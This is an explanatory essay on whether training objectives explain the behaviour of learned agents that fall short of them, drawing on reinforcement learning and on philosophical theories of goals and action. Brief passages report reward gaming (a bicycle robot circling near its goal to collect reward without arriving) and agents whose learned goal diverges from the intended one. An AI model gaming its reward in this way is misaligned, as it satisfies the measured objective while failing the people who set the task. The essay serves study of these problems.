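# Explaining a learned agent's behaviour by a training objective it never fully achieves

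## Training objectives and the ways they go unmet

In machine learning, engineers use a procedure that adjusts a program to raise or lower a numerical score, called the training objective, instead of writing out the program's behaviour by hand. People commonly explain what the finished system does by naming this objective. For example, they say that a backgammon program leaves a piece exposed because its makers trained it to win, or that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, continues a sentence as it does because its makers trained it to predict the next word. But the backgammon program loses some games, and the language model gets many next words wrong. Trained systems almost always fall short of the best possible score, so these explanations cite a result that the system does not fully achieve. Whether they work depends on what people want them to explain and how the system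 falls short.

### Policies, rewards and losses

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its central object is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the field that a policy can be a simple lookup table or involve extensive computation, and that it can be random, giving each action a probability. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

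The reward is the number that the training procedure assigns to behaviour and uses to change the system. The rewards from one complete attempt at a task (an episode) add up to the return. Many formulations, including the one in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025), multiply the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The policy or its environment is usually partly random, so the same policy gets different returns in different episodes. Training therefore optimizes the average return, called the expected return and written J(π), where π is the policy.

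Supervised learning uses examples paired with the right answers. The objective is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the system's answers are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

Neural networks learn through gradient updates. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often millions of times. Each update replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. In reinforcement learning, the step is instead taken in the direction that increases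 expected return, which makes actions that led to high reward more probable. Each update uses only local information, and the procedure never compares all possible policies to pick the best one.

The reward that people cite to explain an agent's behaviour is normally absent once training is over. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that an agent following a fixed policy in an unchanging environment no longer needs it. For example, a robot learning to fold clothes or handle fluids may see its work through a camera, while engineers use thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment and accelerometers only to compute the reward. The robot can keep working after they remove that equipment. Some systems do keep learning in use, but often from another signal. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during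 Deployment* (2020), robots and simulated agents kept adjusting themselves with a loss computed from their own observations because no reward was available. Agents that trade off several objectives by a non-linear rule, which are Vamplew and Foale's main subject, are an exception because they may need to know what rewards they have already collected.

### A corridor with a coin

In an invented example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells and has three moves, each one cell to the left or right. Every training level has a coin at the right end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up the coin and 0 for everything else. It can reach the coin only by moving right all three times. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at each move succeeds one time in eight. After training, the policy moves right with a probability of about 0.973 at each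 move and gets the coin in 92 of 100 episodes.

The best possible policy always steps right and gets the coin. Its expected return, J*, is 1, so the shortfall is J* − J(π) = 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. With a loss, the shortfall is the system's loss minus the lowest possible loss, which is above zero for text because nobody can predict every word. The shortfall is called regret, and theorists often add it up over all the episodes of learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) uses regret minimisation to formalise the problem of learning from as little data as possible.

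An agent's measured shortfall depends on when it is measured. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a simulated car that learned to park. Its average score during training settled at around 50 because the procedure kept inserting random actions to make the car try new things, and some of those actions caused collisions. With the random actions switched off, the policy scored 95.6, close to perfect. Judging what the car had learned by its training scores would therefore have greatly overestimated the shortfall.

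An agent can fall short of its objective without anything going wrong for the people who use it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theory tends to compare performance with the optimum, which cannot distinguish a useful but imperfect agent from a harmful one. They add a second comparison, with the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. A corridor with no agent yields 0, so 0.92 is a good result by that standard.

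### Five ways an objective goes unmet

In the simplest case, an optimum exists but training does not reach it. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, so a learning program can encounter only a tiny fraction of them and must generalise to the rest. Training can also settle early on a mediocre policy. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that got trapped in poor policies while learning to adjust another algorithm's settings, and conjectures that the agent never came across the more rewarding actions during its exploratory phase. The usual remedy is extra randomness, but it does not always help. *POPE* (2026) applied several standard ways of encouraging exploration to a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a set of hard problems. All of them made a similarly small number of problems solvable, while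 the randomness of the model's output rose sharply.

Other objectives describe an ideal that no system of the relevant kind could reach. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses language models that get a reward of 1 when an automatic checker accepts their answer and 0 when it does not. A standard language model gives every string of text some probability above zero, including wrong answers, so its expected reward can approach 1 but never equal it, however long training lasts. The corridor policy also cannot reach its ideal if it is a network of the usual type, because such a network always gives a step to the left some probability above zero. A value for J* therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which policies it covers.

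Engineers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which changes the optimal policy. In Dymetman's formula, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the original model was right half the time and β is 0.41, the optimal policy is right about 92 percent of the time. Its wrong answers look just like the corridor agent's misses, yet its shortfall on the full objective, penalty included, is zero. Without the penalty, the problem is different because more than one policy can earn the top score. A model that always gives the same correct answer would score as well as one that spread its answers over all the correct ones.

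A policy can also do well throughout training and then fail to meet its objective in new settings. J(π) is an average over some range of situations, and a high score on one range doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The corridor policy, for example, might keep walking right if somebody moved the coin to the left end. Vamplew and Foale describe an agent that receives two kinds of reward and whose final score is the smaller of the two totals. Its first move gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and it can choose which of the two its second move gives. An agent that observes the first reward chooses the other one next and scores 4 every time. If it is then deployed with a learned estimate in place of the reward signal, the estimate of the first reward is the average, (2, 2), which never occurred in training and doesn't show which reward the agent received. The agent can now choose correctly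 only half the time, and its mean score drops to 2. A different route, which always gives (3, 3), would have scored 3.

Sometimes the object that the explanation names is absent. In a corridor with no coin, the agent walks to the right end as before, and an observer may still want to say that it is going for the coin. Shortfall is no guide here, because every policy scores 0 in that corridor, so the best score and the shortfall are both 0. The philosopher de Font Reaulx gives a human parallel in slides from 2026. Kurt optimises for holiness, and his psychology can be fully explained even if there is no such property as holiness. On this account, the explanation rests on a quantity inside Kurt that regulates motivation and exists whether or not holiness does.

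Finally, a system may meet its objective without doing what its designers wanted, because the objective was a poor stand-in. The outcome people care about may occur too rarely for a system to learn from it, so engineers often add rewards for intermediate progress. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) separates the reward that guides training from a task objective that measures success over a whole attempt and is never used in training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes 1998 work by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a bicycle-riding robot received reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles near the goal, collecting reward without limit but never arriving.

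### Three questions behind one explanation

The explanation "because it was trained to do X" can answer three different questions, and it may be a good answer to one but a bad answer to another.

The system's training history explains why it has this policy and no other. In the corridor, episodes with three steps to the right produced reward, and the training procedure made those steps more probable. The result is a policy that steps right 97 times in 100. This explanation holds even though the agent misses the coin in eight episodes out of a hundred, because the coins it did collect during training shaped the policy.

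The question may instead be what the behaviour is directed at. The training history does not settle this, because the behaviour could equally be directed at anything that reliably accompanied the reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which happens to be the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. In the corridor, the candidates include the coin, the right-hand end and the reward itself. Turner also makes the empirical prediction that trained agents will probably not come to aim primarily at reward. He allows that this could be wrong for some agents, and the argument about training history does not depend on it.

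Textbook language makes this second question easy to overlook. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward, although in a passage quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) they add that an agent trying to maximise a quantity may never reach the maximum. Their wording reflects the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories and shows that a standard reward function can express the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the ranking to compare every pair of options, even if it rates them as equally good.

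Abel and colleagues doubt that all goals qualify. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, some reasonable attitudes to risk break another of the axioms, and a single number cannot express every combination of several objectives. For explaining behaviour, these exceptions matter less than the direction of the hypothesis. Where it holds, a given goal has a matching reward function, but a system trained on that function may not end up with that goal. Bowling and colleagues treat an agent's goals and its designer's goals as separate cases.

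The remaining question is why the system succeeded or failed on a particular occasion. Suppose the corridor agent steps right, then left, then right, and ends two cells from the coin. Its training explains why such an episode is rare, and the episode counts as a failure if the behaviour is directed at the coin. But the agent missed this time because its second move, drawn at random, was one with a probability of under 3 percent. Many of the parking car's collisions during training were likewise caused by random actions that the training procedure inserted. An agent that keeps moving right when the coin is at the left end needs a different explanation, because no unlucky draw is involved and it will miss the coin in the same way next time.

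## Ascribing a goal to a system that never reaches it

Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers and scientists were asking what makes behaviour directed at an outcome. They mostly discussed animals and simple machines, and they had most trouble with cases where the outcome never came about. For example, a cat waits at a mousehole but no mouse comes out, or a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched but the stream has dried up. Most people would readily say what each animal is after, but it is harder to explain what makes their answer right.

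A statement that a system has a certain goal can be true even if the system never reaches it. Similarly, a knife's function is to cut even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, as the philosopher Matthew Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024). The example counters an old objection that explaining behaviour by its goal would require the future to cause the present. An outcome that never happens cannot cause anything, so the explanation must rest on something about the system as it is now, though there is disagreement about what that is.

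### Goals as patterns of behaviour

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed to study purpose by looking only at an object's inputs and outputs, leaving its inner structure aside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt during the Second World War to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement is not directed to any final condition.

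They had in mind negative feedback, a mechanism in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. For example, a thermostat turns the heating off when the room gets warmer than the set temperature and on again when it gets colder.

Later philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, described the resulting pattern of behaviour with two concepts, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines plasticity as reaching the same outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and persistence as making compensating changes, within a certain range of disturbances, that keep the system on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon hunting over a field is both plastic and persistent, because it reaches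 its prey from wherever it starts and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way. On this theory, a system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome, and that outcome is its goal.

Nagel gave a more formal version. Suppose a system is in state G, and one of its parts changes in a way that would push it out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed at G if the other parts then change so that it returns to G or moves back towards it. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90 percent in mammals. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or perspires, both rates change and together bring the concentration back to 90 percent. A system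 is more goal-directed if it can make up for a wider range of changes.

The theory can ascribe a goal to a system without appealing to a mind or to a designer's intentions. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon could be organised in a way that made it kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended. On their view, its goal would depend on how it behaved. Likewise, a trained policy's goal would depend on its behaviour rather than on the objective its engineers chose.

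Critics objected that the theory covers too much. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after any push that leaves it in the bowl, but few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel added a requirement that the variables governing the system be independent of each other, which excludes the marble because the same laws of motion fix all the forces on it. Bedau replied with the example of a pendulum that has a steel bob and an iron magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism are two independent forces that bring the bob back to rest, but adding a magnet surely does not give a pendulum a goal. Tugby suggests it may be better to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only to a very low degree.

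### The problem of failure

Plasticity and persistence both require a system to reach an outcome or stay on course for it, so critics asked what the theory implies about a system that never succeeds. Israel Scheffler argued in 1963 that the theory lets observers attribute a goal only on the basis of conditions under which similar behaviour occurred in the past. Lowell Nissen later called theories of this type "trial and success" theories. In a passage that Tugby quotes, Nissen complained that such a theory "ignores the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

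Many failures are compatible with the theory. A falcon may miss a pigeon, but falcons often catch them, and the corridor agent usually gets its coin. According to Bedau, the theory requires only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it ever more closely. This includes Dymetman's language models, which can approach a perfect score but never reach it. The theory has difficulty when a system never comes near its supposed goal or reliably produces a different outcome.

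Rosenblueth and colleagues described such a machine themselves. It steers towards a moving light but overshoots when the light moves. It then corrects too strongly in the opposite direction, and each correction overshoots by more than the last until the machine misses the light altogether. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings in widening arcs as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's purpose is to drink, and it seems natural to say that the machine's goal is to hit the light. But if the machine never hits the light, the theory has no past successes from which to infer that goal.

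Scheffler considered no longer requiring that behaviour reach its goal, but found that this creates what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Suppose that a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also the hypothesis that it is after a bird or a bowl of cream, since it gets none of them. If success is not required, indefinitely many goals fit the observed behaviour, and nothing in that behaviour favours one over another. The same problem arises for an agent that walks to the right-hand end of a corridor with no coin in it.

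Feedback from the goal object does not explain goal-directedness either, because the object may not exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, so the fish can receive no signals from it. One could say instead that the cat intends to catch a mouse, but an intention is already directed at an outcome, and the theory was meant to explain such directedness without assuming it.

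### What would have happened if a mouse had appeared

Andrew Woodfield and others saw that the theory should take account of what a system would do as well as what it does. A statement about what would happen if circumstances were different is a counterfactual. In its simplest form, the proposal is that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as necessary. The crouching can therefore have this goal even if no mouse ever appears.

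The same idea clearly applied to dispositions, properties such as fragility and solubility. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Philosophers spent decades trying to state exactly the idea that calling it fragile just means it would break if somebody dropped it. Tugby shows that their difficulties closely match those that earlier writers had with goals.

Suppose the cat's owner would put down salmon, which the cat much prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would turn to the salmon and ignore the mouse. The counterfactual is therefore false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse until then. C. B. Martin's example for dispositions was a live wire connected to a device that switches off the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow on contact, but the wire is live now. In both examples, testing for the property removes it.

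David Lewis proposed in 1997 that an analysis of dispositions should hold the object's relevant internal properties fixed while imagining the test. For the cat, the claim becomes that if a mouse appeared, and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. The salmon is then no longer a counterexample, because it works by changing the cat's state of mind. However, someone has to specify which properties the cat must keep. If they are whatever properties make the cat want a mouse, the analysis defines the goal in terms of itself.

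In Douglas Ehring's example, a bird of prey has the goal of killing but systematically misses its target and generally only wounds. Since it would do the same with any prey it met, the counterfactual analysis wrongly implies that its goal is to wound, even if nothing inside the bird changes. Tugby suggests two ways to understand the case. Perhaps something outside the bird interferes, such as unusual shadows that disorientate it. The bird would then resemble a pile of uranium with boron rods in it, which is still disposed to undergo a chain reaction even though the rods absorb the radiation and prevent it. Alternatively, the bird may merely behave as if its goal were to wound. Similarly, Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if anybody struck it, because a person nearby hates the noise it makes and would tear it apart.

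Ehring's bird is the most important example for trained systems. If an agent stopped one cell short of the coin from every starting point and after every push, the analysis would make that cell its goal and would no longer describe the agent as falling short. Bedau's general objection is that the analysis assigns a defective system the wrong goal, because the system is persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state. A defender of the analysis could reply that Ehring only stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill, and that it is unclear what this adds if nothing the bird would ever do distinguishes killing from wounding. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the analysis unable to count any perfectly consistent error as an error.

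The analysis also attributes too many goals. Perhaps the cat crouching at the hole would catch a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if somebody put one within reach. Both counterfactuals hold while the cat crouches, so they do not show whether it is crouching for the mouse or for the cream.

Woodfield, who did not hold the behavioural theory, considered how its defenders could avoid such cases. They could claim that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacle, and count the absence of something essential, such as the mouse, as an obstacle. But it is hard to define an obstacle. Indefinitely many circumstances would stop a cat from catching a mouse, so nobody can list them all. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the outcome would have occurred unless something had prevented it, which is true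 of every outcome. By this standard, a cat crouching at a mousehole is also directed at catching a bird, because the absence of birds from mouseholes counts as an obstacle, and without obstacles the cat would have caught one.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Tugby counts this among the more promising recent proposals about dispositions. Applied to goals, it would allow a cat to have the goal of catching mice even if it is sometimes distracted and a few mice escape by luck, and we wouldn't have to list the possible obstacles. It would not support ascribing a goal of killing to the bird, which kills in almost none of the relevant cases, and it leaves open which cases are relevant and what proportion is enough. Critics worry that this proposal, too, may be trivial.

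### Other ways to fix the goal

Tugby concludes that trying to reduce goals to anything else may be a mistake. Many philosophers who gave up on reducing dispositions came to regard them as real properties in their own right, which they call powers. A glass would break if dropped because it is fragile, not the other way round. Similarly, a system could have a real property of being directed at an outcome, which would explain why the counterfactuals hold when they do. Failing to reach the outcome would then be ordinary, because many powers never produce what they are powers for. Shadows keep the bird from exercising its power to kill, just as the rods keep the uranium's disposition in check.

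This view clearly explains what it is to have a goal and fail, but it is less useful for working out which goal a particular system has. Two observers can agree that goal-directedness is a real property and still have no way to settle whether the bird's goal is to kill or to wound. Tugby also admits that it is unclear whether powers can account for impossible goals, as a perfect score would be for Dymetman's models.

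Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that a goal-directed system has an internal representation of its goal, which determines what the goal is even if the system never achieves it. This would easily explain Ehring's bird, which represents a dead animal but produces a wounded one. The standard objection is that simple systems do not literally represent anything, although people readily attribute goals to them. A defender of the view must either find a representation in a thermostat or deny that the thermostat has a goal.

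Okasha thinks inner representation is the most promising option for those who think goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world. A representation need not be conscious. A system could have an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with the current state of things, and change things to match, as happens in some animal behaviour. Representation also explains why human actions count as goal-directed even when people are erratic, give up easily or change their minds, and so are neither plastic nor persistent. It is less clear whether the idea extends to all of biology, since something in a tadpole's genes would have to represent an adult frog, which is a much more controversial claim.

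Flexible behaviour is not reliable evidence of such representations. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders don't plan these routes, although they seem to do so by scanning the terrain. They follow a simple rule for which way to move, based on whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view. Someone who attributed a plan to the spider would predict its behaviour fairly well in ordinary surroundings but be wrong about how it works. Answering the corresponding question about neural networks calls for experiments on their internal states.

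A more modest position is that describing a system as having a goal can be useful without being literally true. Okasha defends this position for explanations of evolved behaviour. Biologists may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, but it is a compact way to express why the behaviour evolved. Such descriptions require what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that the organism's traits must all contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Usually they do, but an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. This benefits the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so a biologist who treated the infected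 ant as an agent with one goal would misunderstand it.

On this view, an unreached goal is not a problem, because a description can be useful whether or not the outcome it names occurs. The drawback is that "its goal is to kill" and "its goal is to wound" are no longer competing claims about a hidden fact. An observer should choose whichever predicts better, and may choose differently for different purposes. That may well be enough to forecast what a trained policy will do, but not to determine whether the policy made a mistake.

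### Optimisation as convergence

A theory much like Nagel's has reappeared in discussions of AI, using different terms. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The large basin corresponds to plasticity, and robustness to perturbations corresponds to persistence.

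One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because displacing one ball changes where they all come to rest, so they have no target state to return to. A bottle cap isn't one either, even though it keeps water inside a bottle, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. A ball in a valley does qualify. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and the system is more robust if the valley also contains a robot that can lift the ball over barriers.

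Flint's definition allows for some kinds of failure. It describes a tendency, so a tree is still an optimising system if a storm kills it before it is fully grown. It also applies only within the basin, so a system outside the basin need not reach the target. Flint notes in passing that some targets have no upper limit. A person working to make money can always have a higher bank balance, so they move in a direction without an end point. In such cases it makes little sense to object that the system never reaches its target.

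The problem of failure still applies in full to Flint's definition when a system errs consistently. The target set consists of the configurations towards which the system in fact tends to move, so it can't include an outcome that the system always misses. A field containing Ehring's bird and its prey would converge on wounded prey, so wounded prey would be the target.

The difficulty of multiple goals also applies in part to Flint's definition. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion of such definitions, notes that one could take any sequence of events and argue that the system was optimising for its exact outcome. It does not treat this as a serious challenge, and Flint's conditions exclude most such claims. The final positions of the billiard balls, for example, fail the perturbation test. But a single set of configurations can be described in many ways. In training, the corridor agent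 converges on configurations in which it is at the right-hand end and has the coin. The definition picks out these configurations without indicating which of the two features matters.

In Flint's examples, a computer running gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, is an optimising system whose target is the lowest value of the loss. A trained network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimising system. The lowest loss can therefore be the target of the training process without being the target of anything the trained network does.

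### Counterfactuals that engineers can run

Nobody knows for certain what Scheffler's cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, because the cat will never be in exactly the same state again. But engineers can store a trained policy's parameters and start it as often as they like from the same position in a simulated world. They can change one object and keep everything else the same, even the random draws. Tugby notes that observers can test for plasticity and persistence by placing a system in different situations, and for a policy in a simulator they can do this thousands of times.

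In its ordinary three-move episodes, the corridor agent has no time to make up for a wrong step, so its misses look the same whether or not it would have recovered. Suppose that engineers give the same policy five moves. It now reaches the right-hand end in about 99 episodes out of 100, because it has time to make up for one wrong step. The engineers have learned that the lack of time was an obstacle, without first having to define "obstacle".

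Several of the philosophers' counterexamples are much weaker when experimenters can rerun an episode and change its conditions. If salmon distracts the cat, they can run the same episode with a mouse and no salmon. If shadows disorientate the bird, they can remove the shadows and see whether it starts to kill. If the salmon's stream is gone, they can put it back. They can also specify a range of cases and count, rather than appeal to "a suitable proportion" of cases as a philosopher had to. Lewis's requirement that the system keep its internal properties is also easier to satisfy, because a policy's fixed parameters stay the same when the target appears. Its memory of recent events may still change, though, and experimenters may have to hold that constant too.

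The runs also distinguish goals that ordinarily coincide. If the coin is at the left-hand end and the agent still walks right, it is plastic and persistent with respect to the right-hand end of the corridor, not the coin. But a run can only separate hypotheses that predict different behaviour in it. An agent that follows the coin might be following coins or anything round and yellow. Another run could tell these apart, but no number of runs would leave only one possible description.

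The proportion of successes also depends on which cases the engineers choose to count. A policy might reach the coin in nearly all corridors of ordinary length and in almost no very long ones. Running more episodes makes the estimate for a given mixture of corridors more precise, but it does not show that the mixture was the right one for deciding what the goal is. Scheffler's cream remains a problem for a similar reason. Runs with a mouse, a bird and a bowl of cream would show that the cat goes after all three, but not which of them it was waiting for at the hole. Engineers cannot run any test at all when the goal is impossible or its object could not exist, as may be true of Kurt's holiness.

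The hardest case is a bird whose bad aim has an internal cause, so that it wounds its prey in every environment, with or without shadows. Engineers can still look at what it does next. Striking the wounded animal again fits a goal of killing better than leaving it alone does. If the behaviour is the same in every environment, they would have to alter the policy itself, for instance by correcting the angle at which the bird strikes. The altered bird may then kill every time, but a large enough alteration could make any policy do almost anything. To say that this one removed an obstacle rather than replaced the bird's goal, engineers must already have some idea of what the original goal was.

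## Reasons, intentions and ideals in human action

When a person's plan fails, it is usually still clear what the plan was. If a woman goes to a café to meet her friends and they have all stayed at home, she can still explain the trip by saying that she went to meet them. Philosophers disagree about what makes this explanation true. Some point to the state of mind that led her to go, others to a larger action that she had already begun, and a third group thinks that the end itself, meeting her friends, explains the trip.

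### The end as the content of a desire

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers believed that people's reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains the kneeling by citing a cause. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) largely ended that consensus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant.

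Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, separates two claims in Davidson's theory. The first is that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, usually a desire, and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. If Bob does a headstand to impress Sally, he wants to do things that impress her and believes that a headstand would. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the headstand alone, although people often mention only one of them. The second claim is that the desire and belief must cause the action as well as make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

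This theory can also explain actions whose ends never come about. It requires only that Bob wants to impress Sally and believes that a headstand will do so. If she is looking out of the window or finds headstands tiresome, his belief is false, but it moves him just as a true one would. Even an impossible end can explain an action in this way. For centuries people tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that this is impossible, but anyone who wanted to do it and believed that the next attempt might work had a reason to try, in Davidson's sense.

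The theory accounts for failure by assuming that mental states are about things. Bob desires to impress Sally, and nobody has to infer what he desires from how often he has impressed her. This assumption is reasonable for people, who can usually say what they want. It is much less obviously reasonable for the thermostats and spiders that were problem cases for theories of inner representation.

### Having a reason and acting for it

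Davidson's main argument for the causal claim starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In an example by Alfred Mele that Löhrer quotes, Al believes that mowing his lawn this morning would satisfy two of his desires. He wants to mow at a time that suits his schedule for the week, and he wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by starting her mower at dawn. Mele stipulates that Al mows for only one of these reasons. Both would justify mowing, so we can't determine which one he acted on just by checking whether it fits what he did.

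Davidson answers that Al mowed for the reason that caused him to mow. If convenience was his reason, then his desire to keep to his schedule caused the mowing, and his desire for revenge, though present, did not. Davidson argues by inference to the best explanation. A reason that Al merely had differs from the reason he acted on, and causation would explain the difference. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes must explain it another way, a demand known as Davidson's challenge.

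As with Al's grudge, an objective may fit everything a trained system does without being why the system does it. The corridor agent's steps, for example, fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end equally well. Showing that the behaviour fits an objective is therefore not enough to show that the objective explains it.

The agent's case is more complicated than Al's because the reward for coins did help cause the agent's behaviour, by shaping its policy. But Davidson requires the cause to be the agent's own desire and belief, and many causes of what people do are not their reasons for doing it. Someone who slept badly may snap at a colleague as a result. The bad night explains her remark, but she did not see it as a reason to make the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reserves the term "motivating" for reasons that the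 agent takes to favour an action and that guide her in acting. By that standard, a system's training on an objective may explain its behaviour in the way that a bad night explains a sharp remark. Fred Dretske argued that a history of learning can do more than this to explain what a learner does.

*Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable, whether or not the agent is aware of having a reason for them, from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. When animals behave sensibly without reflection, nature is responsible for their apparent concern with rationality. The distinction fits trained policies closely, since the training procedure could be responsible for the same appearance in them. An observer who saw only sensible steps could not tell which kind of action they were.

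### Causes that work in the wrong way

A fitting desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional, as Davidson himself showed. A mountaineer wants to be rid of the other man on the rope and believes that loosening her grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens involuntarily. Her desire and belief caused the very movement they gave her reason to make, but she did not let go intentionally. Davidson therefore required the attitudes to cause the action "in the right way", and he thought it futile to try to define that phrase in causal terms.

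Mele tried to do so by imagining agents whose brains have an extra mechanism. It passes on commands to the muscles only if they come directly from an intention, and blocks any that come from nervousness. Such agents could never drop anybody by accident in the way the mountaineer does. Löhrer replies that the mechanism would exclude too much. A competitor's intention to do as well as possible often causes excitement, and she may need that excitement to reach her best performance, which she still does intentionally.

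This is a good objection to a ban on nervousness, but a defender of the causal theory could appeal to control instead. The nervous competitor's intention keeps guiding her movements, and she would correct a slip, whereas the mountaineer's intention has no influence once her hand starts to shake. Requiring continued guidance would separate the two cases, though it would leave open how much guidance is enough. George Schueler and others raise a more general doubt. They argue that causes simply occur, so calling one deviant means comparing it with a course of events that somebody regards as correct, and that standard needs a source.

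### Actions in progress

Elizabeth Anscombe had given a different account in *Intention* (1957). One of her examples is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the water tank of a house. He can say that he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and that he is pumping because he is filling the tank. He explains each action as part of a larger one that he is also doing, without mentioning a desire.

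Michael Thompson developed this idea into a theory that rests on a point of grammar, as Speaks (2009) describes in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*. "John was walking to school" and "John walked to school" are both in the past tense, but only the second implies that he got there. Linguists call this a difference of aspect. The imperfective "was walking" presents the event as under way, while the perfective "walked" presents it as complete. Thompson noticed that when people explain one action by another, the explaining verb is always imperfective. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason, but "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" does not, or at least not naturally.

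If Thompson is right, explanations of this type never depended on success. A woman steps off the kerb because she is crossing the road. If a shout makes her turn back halfway, she never gets across, but it is still true that she was crossing, and that explains her step. Anscombe had already observed that people can be doing something they never finish, if it takes time and something interrupts them.

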